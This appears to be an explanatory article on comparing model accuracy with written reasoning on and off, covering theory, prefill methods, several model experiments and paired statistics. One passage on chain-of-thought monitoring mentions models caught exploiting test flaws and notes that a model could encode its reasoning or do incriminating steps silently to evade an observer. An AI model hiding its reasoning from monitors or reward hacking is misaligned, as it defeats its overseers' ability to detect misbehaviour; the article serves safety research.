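# Comparing accuracy with thinking on and off to test whether a model needs its written reasoning

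## Why a model might need to write its reasoning down

Some language models can answer a question with or without writing out their reasoning first. A researcher can give a model the same questions in both settings and subtract its accuracy without written reasoning from its accuracy with it. A large difference suggests that the model does work in the text that it cannot do without writing. The experiment matters mostly to people who work on AI safety. Many of them hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and they expect that reasoning to be most informative on tasks the model cannot do without writing it down.

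### Chains of thought and hybrid models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes as intermediate steps before its final answer. The earliest CoTs came from prompting, when users found that asking a model to go step by step often improved its answers to arithmetic and logic problems. Developers later began training models to write an extended CoT before they reply or act, and a model trained this way is called a reasoning model. It writes its CoT in a thinking block, a marked part of the output that comes before the reply. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reinforcement learning stage of this training rewards the final answer and usually doesn't score the steps, so the CoT takes whatever form helps the model reach rewarded answers.

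A hybrid model is a single set of weights that can run with the thinking block on or off. The first widely used example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic presented on 24 February 2025 as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). Alibaba (2025) followed on 29 April with Qwen3, a family of eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Anyone can download the Qwen3 weights, and researchers have used them heavily for this kind of experiment. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with thinking and examples with an empty thinking block. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), only the flagship models went through this stage. The smaller ones learned both modes by training on the flagships' outputs.

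In July 2025 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released separate thinking and non-thinking versions of two of the models, but hybrids did not disappear. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests the newer Qwen3.5 models in both modes. The 27-billion-parameter version answered 67.0% of the questions correctly with thinking on and 53.4% with thinking off. This 13.6-point difference is the mode gap, which is accuracy with thinking on minus accuracy with thinking off for the same model and questions. A model may still write steps in its reply with thinking off, so the mode gap can differ from the direct-answer gap, which researchers measure by making the model answer without writing any steps first. The theory below concerns direct answers.

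### One trip through the layers

Suppose there are five boxes and a coin in box 2. Someone swaps the contents of boxes 2 and 4, then of 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 5, and finally 3 and 5. A person who keeps notes writes the coin's position after each swap: 4, 1, 1, 5, 3. To write each entry, they need only the previous position and the next swap. Without notes, they have to keep track of the position in their head.

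Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. At each token position the model computes a set of numbers, and each layer updates them by reading what the layer below computed at that position and at earlier ones. The top layer yields the next token. Results therefore travel upwards only. Something the model works out in layer 40 cannot reach layer 10, at the same position or at any later one, unless the model writes a token. The token then enters at the bottom of the stack as fresh input, and the next trip through the layers can build on it. Korbak and colleagues describe the CoT for this reason as the model's working memory. (Some experimental designs loop internal results back without writing anything, and the argument does not cover them.)

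The serial depth of a task is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. One pass through the model's layers can perform only a fixed number of these steps, however long the prompt. A longer prompt adds positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. A model that writes the coin's position after every swap gets a new pass for each token, and each pass only has to find the last position written, look up the next swap, and write the result.

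A model that answers directly could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, instead of going through the list one swap at a time. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds of merging, which might well fit into a network with dozens of layers. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list while the number of layers stays fixed, so any given model answering directly must fail on a long enough list.

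He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured where that happens in small transformers trained from scratch. Their task has the same form as the box puzzle. The model reads a list of elements from A5, a mathematical group with 60 members, and gives their product. When answering directly, a two-layer network kept the running product correct for about the first 8 elements, a four-layer network for about 30, and an eight-layer network for about 110. The researchers had given these networks the correct running product at every position during training, so a lack of feedback did not cause the failures. Four-layer networks that wrote out each running product solved every length tested, up to 128 elements.

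### The theorems and their limits

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) put the argument into mathematical form. Both use circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them as the input grows. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth, whose width can grow polynomially with the input and whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of wires. Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in TC0. The class NC1 allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the pairwise merging of swaps requires. Composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if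 TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed transformer can solve the five-box puzzle directly at every length.

The standard conjecture is that the two complexity classes differ, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still treats it as unproved. With four or fewer boxes, the rearrangements form a solvable group, for which fixed-depth shortcuts exist, but those shortcuts no longer work with five or more.

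Merrill and Sabharwal then find that how much a CoT adds depends on its length relative to the input length n.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, which excludes five-box tracking if the conjecture holds |
| About log n | At most slightly more; they know of no concrete reasoning problem that benefits |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, five-box tracking included |
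| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly generalised transformer. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by showing that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates if it writes T tokens, one for each gate's output. On each pass through its layers, the model looks up the two values that feed the next gate, computes that gate and writes the result. The result then enters the first layer as input, which resets its depth to zero. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps enlarges the set of problems a transformer can solve.

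Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Without a CoT, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the level of random guessing among five options, but even shallow networks learned the task when they had a CoT. The written steps might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers also trained networks that received the intermediate results as labels but had to answer without writing them. Those networks did better than the ones trained on answers alone but much worse than the ones with a CoT.

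All of this concerns what is possible in principle. The lower rows of the table mean that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that most of this literature deals with what transformers can express, and much less with what they learn. He and colleagues saw this gap in their experiments. One of their tasks has a fixed-depth solution that could in principle let a transformer answer every question correctly. Because training did not find it, their networks without a CoT answered only one in four questions correctly at 128 elements.

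The upper limit only rules out a transformer that is right on every input of every length, so a model could still score close to 100% while failing on a tiny share of inputs. To address this, He and colleagues use average accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it, and prove that a transformer whose CoT has been replaced by irrelevant text cannot exceed that ceiling, however it was trained. For products in A5, the ceiling on long inputs is almost the same as the guessing rate, 1 in 60. When they overwrote the CoT of their small networks, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

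These results are hard to apply to a model in use because they concern long inputs. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the same problem in words. The prompt described an object's starting orientation, a list of rotations and the effect of each rotation, and the model had to name the final orientation out of 60. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on lists of four rotations with its full CoT and 29% on lists of eight. Without a CoT, no model in the family scored above 3% at any length. The models clearly needed the text, but the theorem can hardly be the reason, since four rotations is too short a list for it to apply to a network of that size. The models also did equally badly without a CoT on two companion tasks that fixed-depth circuits can solve. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* likewise warns that such bounds do not establish the cause of errors on inputs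 of finite length.

So the theory gives good reason to expect that some tasks will require written steps, but only experiments can show which tasks those are for a particular model.

### Load-bearing and decorative reasoning

Written reasoning is load-bearing when the correct answer depends on it, and decorative when the model would have given the same answer anyway. He and colleagues measure this dependence by replacing the finished chain of thought (CoT) and recording how much accuracy the model loses. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a finer test, which corrupts one intermediate step, cuts off everything after it and makes the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, it depended little on the corrupted step. In these tests, the CoT went from decorative to load-bearing as tasks became harder for the model in question. A weak model can therefore need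 written reasoning for a problem that a strong model would solve without it.

The two kinds can also mix within a single text, so a model may need its CoT as a whole even when many of the steps contribute little. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored individual steps by their causal effect on the answer and found steps with a large effect interleaved with steps that had almost none. By this measure, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, were decorative. Some of the decorative steps were passages in which a model appeared to check its own work.

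### Three questions that often run together

Discussions of thinking on and off often merge three questions: whether thinking raises accuracy, whether the model's answer depends on the content of its written reasoning, and whether an observer can learn what they want to know from that reasoning. The on/off comparison directly addresses the first question, for the model and the problems tested. The other two need further evidence, because the three questions can have different answers.

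Turning thinking on can raise accuracy even if the words are irrelevant. Filler tokens, which are irrelevant text placed before the answer, give the model extra positions to compute over, and He and colleagues accept that this can help on tasks that split into parallel parts. A model can also rely on reasoning it doesn't need. For example, it may be able to add two numbers without a CoT but still copy whatever total its CoT ends on. Turning the CoT off then doesn't lower accuracy, but editing it changes the answer. Researchers therefore have to edit the content of the CoT to find out whether it matters.

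How much the text reveals to an observer is a separate question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways to predict a model's answer partway through its CoT: a classifier applied to the model's internal activations, forcing the model to answer early, and a second model that sees only the text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mainly tests recall, the classifier and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the CoT, while the second model could not identify the answer until later. On harder questions, the second model lagged much less behind the other two methods.

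An observer concerned with safety usually wants to know something other than the model's answer, such as whether an AI agent is about to sabotage its task. Korbak et al. give two reasons why the CoT might show this. The model may be unable to do the task without writing its reasoning down (necessity), or it may tend to write down what it is doing (propensity). Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, but it is unclear how often they needed to. Even a model that needs to write its reasoning down may not reveal what the observer wants to know. It could use words in a private sense that no reader can decode, or write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part silently. He et al. likewise point out that nothing in their theorems requires a CoT to be faithful or readable by humans. Monitorability here means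 how well an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from its CoT. Measuring it requires an observer, a property to predict and a record of how often the predictions come true, none of which an accuracy score provides.

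## Ways to switch the reasoning off, and what each leaves running

To measure what written reasoning contributes, a researcher has to stop the model from writing it. Most available methods only empty or remove the thinking block, so the model can still write out its working in the reply. The exception is starting the reply with an answer prefix, such as "The final answer is:", so that the model has to give its answer next.

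| Method, from loosest to strictest | What the researcher sets | What the model can still write before its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort | A level of effort for the whole response | A chain of thought on harder questions, and steps in the reply |
| Provider's switch | Thinking disabled | Steps in the reply |
| Empty thinking block | A block that opens and closes with nothing inside | Steps in the reply |
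| Prefilled thinking block | A block containing a sentence that declares the thinking finished | Steps in the reply |
| Answer prefix | The words that introduce the answer | Nothing, if the answer is short |

The switch, the empty block and the prefilled block all leave the model equally free to write reasoning steps in its reply. Which one to use depends mostly on what the provider permits and which format the model was trained on.

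### The provider's switch and the effort setting

Some providers of closed models offer a setting that disables thinking. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, shows the normal output for a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking block contains three lines of division and the result, 21. The reply then gives the method, which is to divide and take remainders using the Euclidean algorithm. Disabling thinking removes the block, but the model can still write out the same divisions in its reply.

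Not every Claude model accepts the setting.

| Claude models | Accept thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | At high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No, but at high effort or below another setting turns off thinking before the reply |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5 to 5.2, Mythos 5 to 5.2, Mythos Preview | No |

On Sonnet 5.5, the alternative setting still allows progress updates between tool calls. Without tools, the response contains only text, so on an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark the setting is equivalent to turning thinking off. Opus 4.8 allows thinking to be turned off at any effort level. Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date to 24 July 2026, doesn't allow it at the two highest levels, and Opus 5.5 doesn't allow it at all. On Opus 5, the thinking-on runs should therefore also stay at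 high effort or below, because otherwise the comparison changes the effort as well as the thinking.

Lowering the effort setting is a looser control than turning thinking off. *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to running Claude on AWS, says that Claude always thinks at high effort, while at low effort it keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks. A low-effort run therefore mixes answers produced with and without thinking, and the model still thinks on the questions it treats as hard, where thinking is most likely to matter. The difference in accuracy between high and low effort can easily be smaller than the difference between thinking on and off, so it shouldn't be used as a substitute.

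The thinking-on runs can also mix responses with and without thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses each request and may answer a simple factual question without a thinking block. Both settings then produce the same kind of output, so a gap of zero on those questions doesn't measure what thinking would have added. Researchers can find these cases by checking each response for a thinking block. An empty text field inside a block doesn't show that the model skipped thinking, because the newer Claude models withhold the text by default.

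Leaving the setting out of the request is risky as well. A request that doesn't mention thinking runs without it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but AWS warns that it runs with thinking on Sonnet 5. A researcher who reused an old script on the newer model could have thinking on in both conditions and so find no gap in accuracy.

Asking the model in the prompt not to think is less dependable than any switch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the example of asking for a direct answer without deliberation. Fable 5.1 usually follows this instruction, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

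### Qwen3's empty thinking block

A Qwen3 user can add a no-think instruction to a message, and the model then writes an empty thinking block before its reply. Anyone who runs the weights can also insert the empty block, so that the first word the model produces is part of the reply. Qwen3 was trained on this format.

The reply can still contain the kind of reasoning that would have gone in the thinking block. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning leakage and gives an example from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Given a geometry problem with thinking off, Qwen3-8B produced an empty thinking block, then a reply that included "Wait" and a remark that something was not correct. It answered 51, whereas with thinking on it found the right answer, 113.

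They then measured how much Qwen3-8B wrote in each mode and counted all the reflective words (such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively") in its replies. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Average tokens, thinking on | Average tokens, thinking off | Reflective words, thinking on | Reflective words, thinking off |
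|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11,578 | 4,677 | 23,222 | 24 |
| MATH500 | 4,419 | 1,044 | 154,670 | 113 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7,481 | 1,245 | 131,701 | 196 |

On AIME 2024, the reflective words almost vanished with thinking off, but the model still wrote several pages per problem, about 40% as much as with thinking on. Someone who counted only reflective words would conclude that the switch had worked. Wang and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge the replies. It found implicit reasoning in 98% of the thinking-off replies to AIME problems that the word count had flagged.

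For comparison, they ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. It averaged 1,729 tokens on AIME 2024 and used no reflective words. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole difference of almost 3,000 tokens, since Qwen2.5 is also a much weaker model. It solved 6.67% of the problems and may have written less because it had fewer approaches to try.

Qwen2.5 also wrote more than direct answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so nearly all of those 1,729 tokens must be something other than the answer. Yet the judge classed the replies as containing no reasoning. Wang and colleagues set out to detect text that backtracks or runs unusually long. An ordinary worked solution also counts as reasoning when the question is whether a model needs to write its steps down.

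A model without a thinking block can do about as well as one that has it. Wang and colleagues tested a separate non-thinking release of Qwen3-4B, which solved 63.33% of the AIME 2024 problems. The hybrid Qwen3-4B with thinking on solved 61.67% in one set of runs and 68.00% in another. The non-thinking release wrote 9,932 tokens per problem, so it had evidently learned to reason at length in its replies.

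Wang and colleagues suspect that leakage arises because both modes use the same feed-forward weights, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. They trained two models on the same data, both starting from the non-thinking Qwen3-4B release. One had a separate set of these weights for each mode, and the other was fine-tuned in the ordinary way. With thinking on, the two models scored almost the same on AIME 2024, 61.33% for the split model and 60.00% for the ordinary one. With thinking off, the split model wrote less than half as much (4,101 tokens against 8,665) but scored higher, 44.67% against 35.33%. The mode gap was therefore 16.7 points for the split model and 24.7 for the ordinary one. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so some of that difference may be noise, but it suggests that the mode gap depends partly on how well a developer has trained the thinking-off mode.

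### A block that says the thinking is finished

Some reasoning models have no setting that turns thinking off, but filling in the thinking block for them can serve as a substitute. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They opened the thinking block, wrote "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." inside it, closed it and let the model continue from there.

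They compared this with normal thinking on seven benchmarks. Four contain competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and the mathematical part of OlympiadBench), and one contains programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The other two, MiniF2F and ProofNet, require proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

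On MiniF2F and ProofNet, the model did about as well with the prefilled block as with thinking, at every number of attempts tested, and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five benchmarks, it did worse with the prefilled block when given one attempt, but the gap narrowed with more attempts and closed at the largest number tested. Across all seven, the prefilled block cut token use by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model behaved similarly on the AIME problems.

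Ma and colleagues also compared the two settings at roughly equal token counts. On AMC 2023, with about 700 tokens per problem, the model scored 51.3% with the prefilled block and 28.9% with thinking. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher with one attempt per problem but lower with two or more. On LiveCodeBench, thinking scored higher with one attempt even on a small token budget, probably because the prefilled block saved few tokens there.

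These results are useful to a company that wants cheap, quick answers. Ma and colleagues ran several short solutions in parallel and used the model's own confidence to choose among them. On OlympiadBench this scored 55.79%, against 54.1% for a single full run with thinking, and took about a ninth of the time, measured in tokens.

The model went on reasoning after the prefilled block, so the results don't show that it can do without written reasoning. Ma and colleagues print its complete output for one AIME 2024 problem, which gives two equations in logarithms and asks for the product xy. With thinking on, the model wrote 6,099 tokens, including a long attempt to solve an equation by trial and error. With the prefilled block it wrote 373, but the reply still contained a short chain of thought. The model applied the power rule for logarithms to both equations, used the fact that the two logarithms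 are reciprocals, arrived at 50 = 2xy and answered 25. It did this even though the user's message asked for the answer directly, without any thinking process. The message in the thinking run asked for careful step-by-step reasoning, so the two runs also differed in their instructions.

The same problem affects the formal proofs, where a correct answer is itself a series of steps. A model writing a Lean proof is writing down its reasoning whatever its thinking block contains, which may be part of why the block made so little difference. Ma and colleagues leave the cause open. There was also little room for a difference on ProofNet, since the model solved only 5.52% of the problems in one attempt even with full thinking.

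The 28.9% accuracy with thinking on at 700 tokens largely reflects unfinished reasoning. When a run reached its limit, the researchers closed the thinking block if it was still open and appended "Final Answer:", so the model had to answer from whatever it had written so far. A 700-token limit would have interrupted many thinking runs early, whereas a short solution often fits.

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) simplified the method by dropping the sentence and leaving the block empty. With a generous limit of 16,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 53.5% on AIME 2024 with thinking and 24.2% without. The thinking block therefore helped a good deal on hard problems, but leaving it empty did not produce direct answers here either, since the thinking-off replies averaged 1,929 tokens.

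Further training can also move reasoning into the reply. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the 7B model when to skip its thinking block. On the questions where the trained model chose to skip it, the share of thinking-off replies containing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" rose from 0.9% before the training to 4.2% after it. The team suggests withholding the reward from such replies to prevent this. Researchers who test a new version of a model should therefore check its thinking-off replies again.

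### The answer prefix

To get a direct answer, the researcher also has to write the beginning of the reply. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, the user asks for the Greek name of the sun and offers three options. The reply already begins with "The best answer is (", so the model would naturally continue with a single letter. For the logarithm problem, the researcher would supply an empty thinking block and "Final Answer:", and the model would output 25 or some other number, with no working before it.

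The model still computes silently in its layers as it reads the question and produces the answer. The prefix also gives it a few extra positions to compute over, as filler tokens do. The model may still write out reasoning after the prefix, for example by continuing with "we first need to find". Limiting the reply to a few tokens keeps this short, but the researcher then has to decide in advance how to score replies that contain no answer, and should report how many there were.

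The method suits questions with short answers, such as a letter, a number or a name, but it doesn't work well for programs and proofs. When Ma and colleagues cut off a run on a programming task, they opened a code block in place of "Final Answer:", so that the model had to produce code immediately. But code can contain reasoning too. In one of their printed examples, comments in the Lean proof explain the argument.

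Anyone with a model's weights can use an answer prefix, because they assemble the whole text the model continues. This is a major reason Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek models appear so often in this research. Ma and colleagues left closed models out of their study because they could not intervene in them.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling for skipping preambles and enforcing formats, in its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Another version of the guide, with Claude Opus 4 in its example, added that prefilling worked only with extended thinking (Anthropic's name for the thinking mode at the time) turned off. Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 return an error when a request contains a prefilled reply.

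On some Claude models, a developer can also require a call to a particular tool. Anthropic states that the response then starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accept forced tool calls even though they cannot run with thinking disabled. On these models, a tool whose only input is a whole number would come close to an answer prefix, although the call format could itself affect accuracy. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos reject forced tool calls. On Fable 5.2, an outside researcher can lower the effort but cannot disable thinking, prefill the reply or force a tool call.

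### Choosing between the mode gap and the direct-answer gap

The two gaps differ by whatever the model gains from writing steps in its reply:

direct-answer gap = mode gap + (accuracy with thinking off − accuracy of direct answers)

Zhang and colleagues' 7B model had a mode gap of 29.3 points on AIME 2024. Suppose it would have scored 4% if forced to answer at once. The direct-answer gap would then be 49.5 points, with 20.2 of them due to the steps in the reply. A researcher who looked only at the mode gap would miss those 20.2 points and understate how much the model depends on written steps. In the extreme case, a model that moves all of its working into the reply has a mode gap of zero, even if it cannot solve any problem without writing.

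The mode gap is the right measure for someone deciding whether to pay for thinking, since it compares the two modes as people use them. It also shows how much accuracy the model loses without a thinking block, which is useful to an observer who reads only those blocks. The direct-answer gap is a better measure of whether the model needs its written reasoning. An observer who reads everything the model writes may not care whether the steps appear in the thinking block or the reply, and wants to know what the model can do without writing any steps.

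The direct-answer gap can instead overstate how much a model needs its written reasoning. A model that has learned to reason before it answers may do badly after an answer prefix partly because the situation is unfamiliar. All three accuracies are therefore worth reporting, along with the average length of the thinking-off replies. The two gaps will be nearly the same if those replies are only a few tokens long. When the replies run to thousands of tokens, as Qwen3-8B's did on AIME 2024, the mode gap mostly compares a long chain of thought with a shorter one.

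Agents work through a task over many tool calls, so there is often no single answer to force, and the mode gap may be all that a researcher can measure. The researcher then needs to examine the text between tool calls as closely as the reply. Sonnet 5.5, for example, still writes progress updates between tool calls when thinking before the reply is turned off, and an update that interprets the last result and plans the next step can partly replace a thinking block.

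## Measuring the gap

Researchers measure the mode gap and the direct-answer gap with the same kind of experiment. They run one set of weights on the same questions in both conditions, several times per question, and extract and mark the answers in the same way. The token limit has to be high enough for the thinking to finish. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, and mistakes in the set-up can create a gap or hide one.

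### Setting up the two runs

A low token limit can badly distort the result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with its normal score of about 92%. Thinking was on by mistake, and the limit stopped the model before it reached its answers. Comparing that score with one from a thinking-off run would have made thinking look very harmful.

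Truncation can also make thinking look helpful. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) counted how often a model settled on a wrong answer to a trick question about getting to a car wash. With thinking on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it did so in 45–95% of runs, depending on the condition. But 31 runs stopped in the middle of the thinking block without an answer, so they could not count as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every run finished and the range rose to 85–100%.

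Researchers should therefore count, for each mode, the runs that reached the limit and the runs with no readable answer. *StemBind* (2026) did this for ten pairs of direct and thinking runs on visual puzzles, and in no case did more than 5.4% reach the limit. Even a limit of 32,768 tokens may not be enough for everything. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that thinking runs on AIME problems still produced an answer slightly less often than thinking-off runs. If 3% of thinking runs hit the limit and count as wrong, accuracy with enough room could be up to 3 points higher. (Giving both modes the same small budget, as Ma and colleagues did, measures efficiency instead.)

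The same answer parser can be less accurate in one mode than in the other. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, using GPT-5 to judge the final answers, and checked the judge against fixed rules on questions with whole-number answers. Where the rules found an answer, the two methods agreed on 99.3% of runs. Nearly all the disagreements came from rules that guessed which number was the answer, typically because they picked an intermediate result from a long derivation. Those rules were needed for 46% of the responses with reasoning on and 26% with it off. Errors this rare cannot explain a gap of tens of points, but they could matter for a gap of one point.

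Sampling settings can also differ between modes. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. That may be reasonable if each mode works best at its own temperature, but the accuracy gap then includes the effect of the temperature difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers. In one of his constructed examples, lowering it from 1 to 0 raises accuracy from 67% to 75%.

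### Why the weights must be the same

Two releases that share a name, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, are separate sets of weights, so the difference in their accuracy includes the effects of everything the developer did differently in training. For this pair, Park and colleagues' results show how much of the difference appears without changing the weights. The Instruct model scored 7.4% when the prompt demanded only the final answer and 62.2% when the prompt asked it to solve the problem. The Thinking model scored 74.0%. Of the 66.6 points between the lowest and highest scores, 54.8 came from changing the Instruct model's prompt, and the other 11.8 came with the switch to the Thinking model.

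Using a separate model as the baseline can bias the gap in either direction. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) trained three models from the same base: one on examples with thinking, one on examples without, and a hybrid on a mixture. With thinking off, the hybrid was more accurate than the model trained only on examples without thinking, and it wrote much longer replies. Using that separate model as the baseline would have given a larger gap. Using a strong Instruct release as the baseline makes the gap smaller. On the agent benchmark in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), the original Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking off barely beat Qwen2.5-14B, a far smaller and older model, while the Instruct version that Qwen released in July 2025 ranked first.

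An Instruct model may also reason in its replies instead of answering directly. The non-thinking Qwen3-4B release does so at length, even when the prompt includes the hybrid models' no-think instruction. Wang and colleagues found that the instruction shortened the replies only slightly and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.66 points.

A study's design can change its conclusion. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) rated models on "warm restraint", a quality of their manner, instead of accuracy. Turning thinking on made none of 11 hybrid models significantly worse, and the average change was +0.17 (95% interval −0.17 to +0.57). Drops of 1.9 to 2.7 between separately trained chat and reasoning models had earlier looked like evidence that reasoning does harm.

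### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions once in each mode.

| | Right with thinking off | Wrong with thinking off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with thinking on | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Wrong with thinking on | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Accuracy is 80% with thinking on and 50% with it off. Of the n questions, the model answers b correctly only with thinking on and c correctly only with thinking off.

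gap = (b − c) / n = (70 − 10) / 200 = 30 points

standard error = √[((b + c)/n − gap²) / n] = √[(0.40 − 0.09) / 200] ≈ 3.9 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 22 to 38 points. This calculation pairs the two modes' results on each question. Treating the scores as if they came from different questions would give a slightly wider interval, 21 to 39. Pairing narrows the interval more when the two modes tend to succeed on the same questions.

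McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. If thinking made no difference, a question that only one mode gets right would be equally likely to belong to either mode, like a coin toss. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 80 = 45

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one as high as 45 less than once in a billion trials. The calculation excludes the 120 questions on which the modes agree. Some researchers, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 43.5 here.

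When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 problems and breaks 1. The improvement is 35 points, larger than the gap above, but the exact probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 3.9%. A benchmark as small as AIME, which has 30 problems a year, can therefore show a large gap even when the evidence for a real difference is weak.

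The average also doesn't show the losses, which are questions the model answers correctly only with thinking off. Here, turning thinking on gained 70 correct answers and lost 10, but 60 gains with no losses, or 100 gains with 40 losses, would give the same two accuracies. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) sorts questions into the same four groups and calls a question solved only with thinking off an "intuitive leap".

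If a model answers a question correctly with thinking off but incorrectly with it on, that loss doesn't prove that thinking did harm. A model that solves a question half the time in either mode has a one in four chance of a loss when it is run once in each. Forty such questions would produce about ten losses and ten gains. Telling a real loss from chance requires repeated runs. Park and colleagues found one exam question that GPT-OSS-120B usually got right on a low reasoning budget but got wrong in all five attempts on a higher one.

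### Several runs per question

When a model answers each of 200 questions several times in each mode, the researcher averages the scores for each question in each mode and subtracts one average from the other. The gap is the mean of the 200 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √200. Ten runs per question still give only 200 independent observations, so counting the answers as 2,000 separate results would make the confidence interval too narrow.

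Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise caused by a model's varying answers from the noise caused by the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind, but it is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging over runs. With both, 2 to 4 points are enough. Each extra run helps less than the one before. Miller calculates that when questions are evenly spread in difficulty, two runs per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

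The standard error also needs adjusting when several questions concern the same passage or are translations of one another, because the model tends to get them right or wrong together. Miller found that this adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark. Another option is the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new set of questions at random from the original set. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) did this 4,000 times with 304 questions, keeping all the results for each question together.

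A researcher who tests many tasks will find some gaps by chance. *SyntaxBench* (2026) makes 18 comparisons for each pair of models and uses a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual 5% threshold by 18.

### Guessing, ceilings and floors

If each of the 200 questions has four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. The usual correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options:

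corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The correction lowers 80% to 73% and 50% to 33%, so the gap grows from 30 to 40 points. The interval around the gap widens in proportion and now runs from about 30 to 50 points, because the correction rescales the scores without adding evidence.

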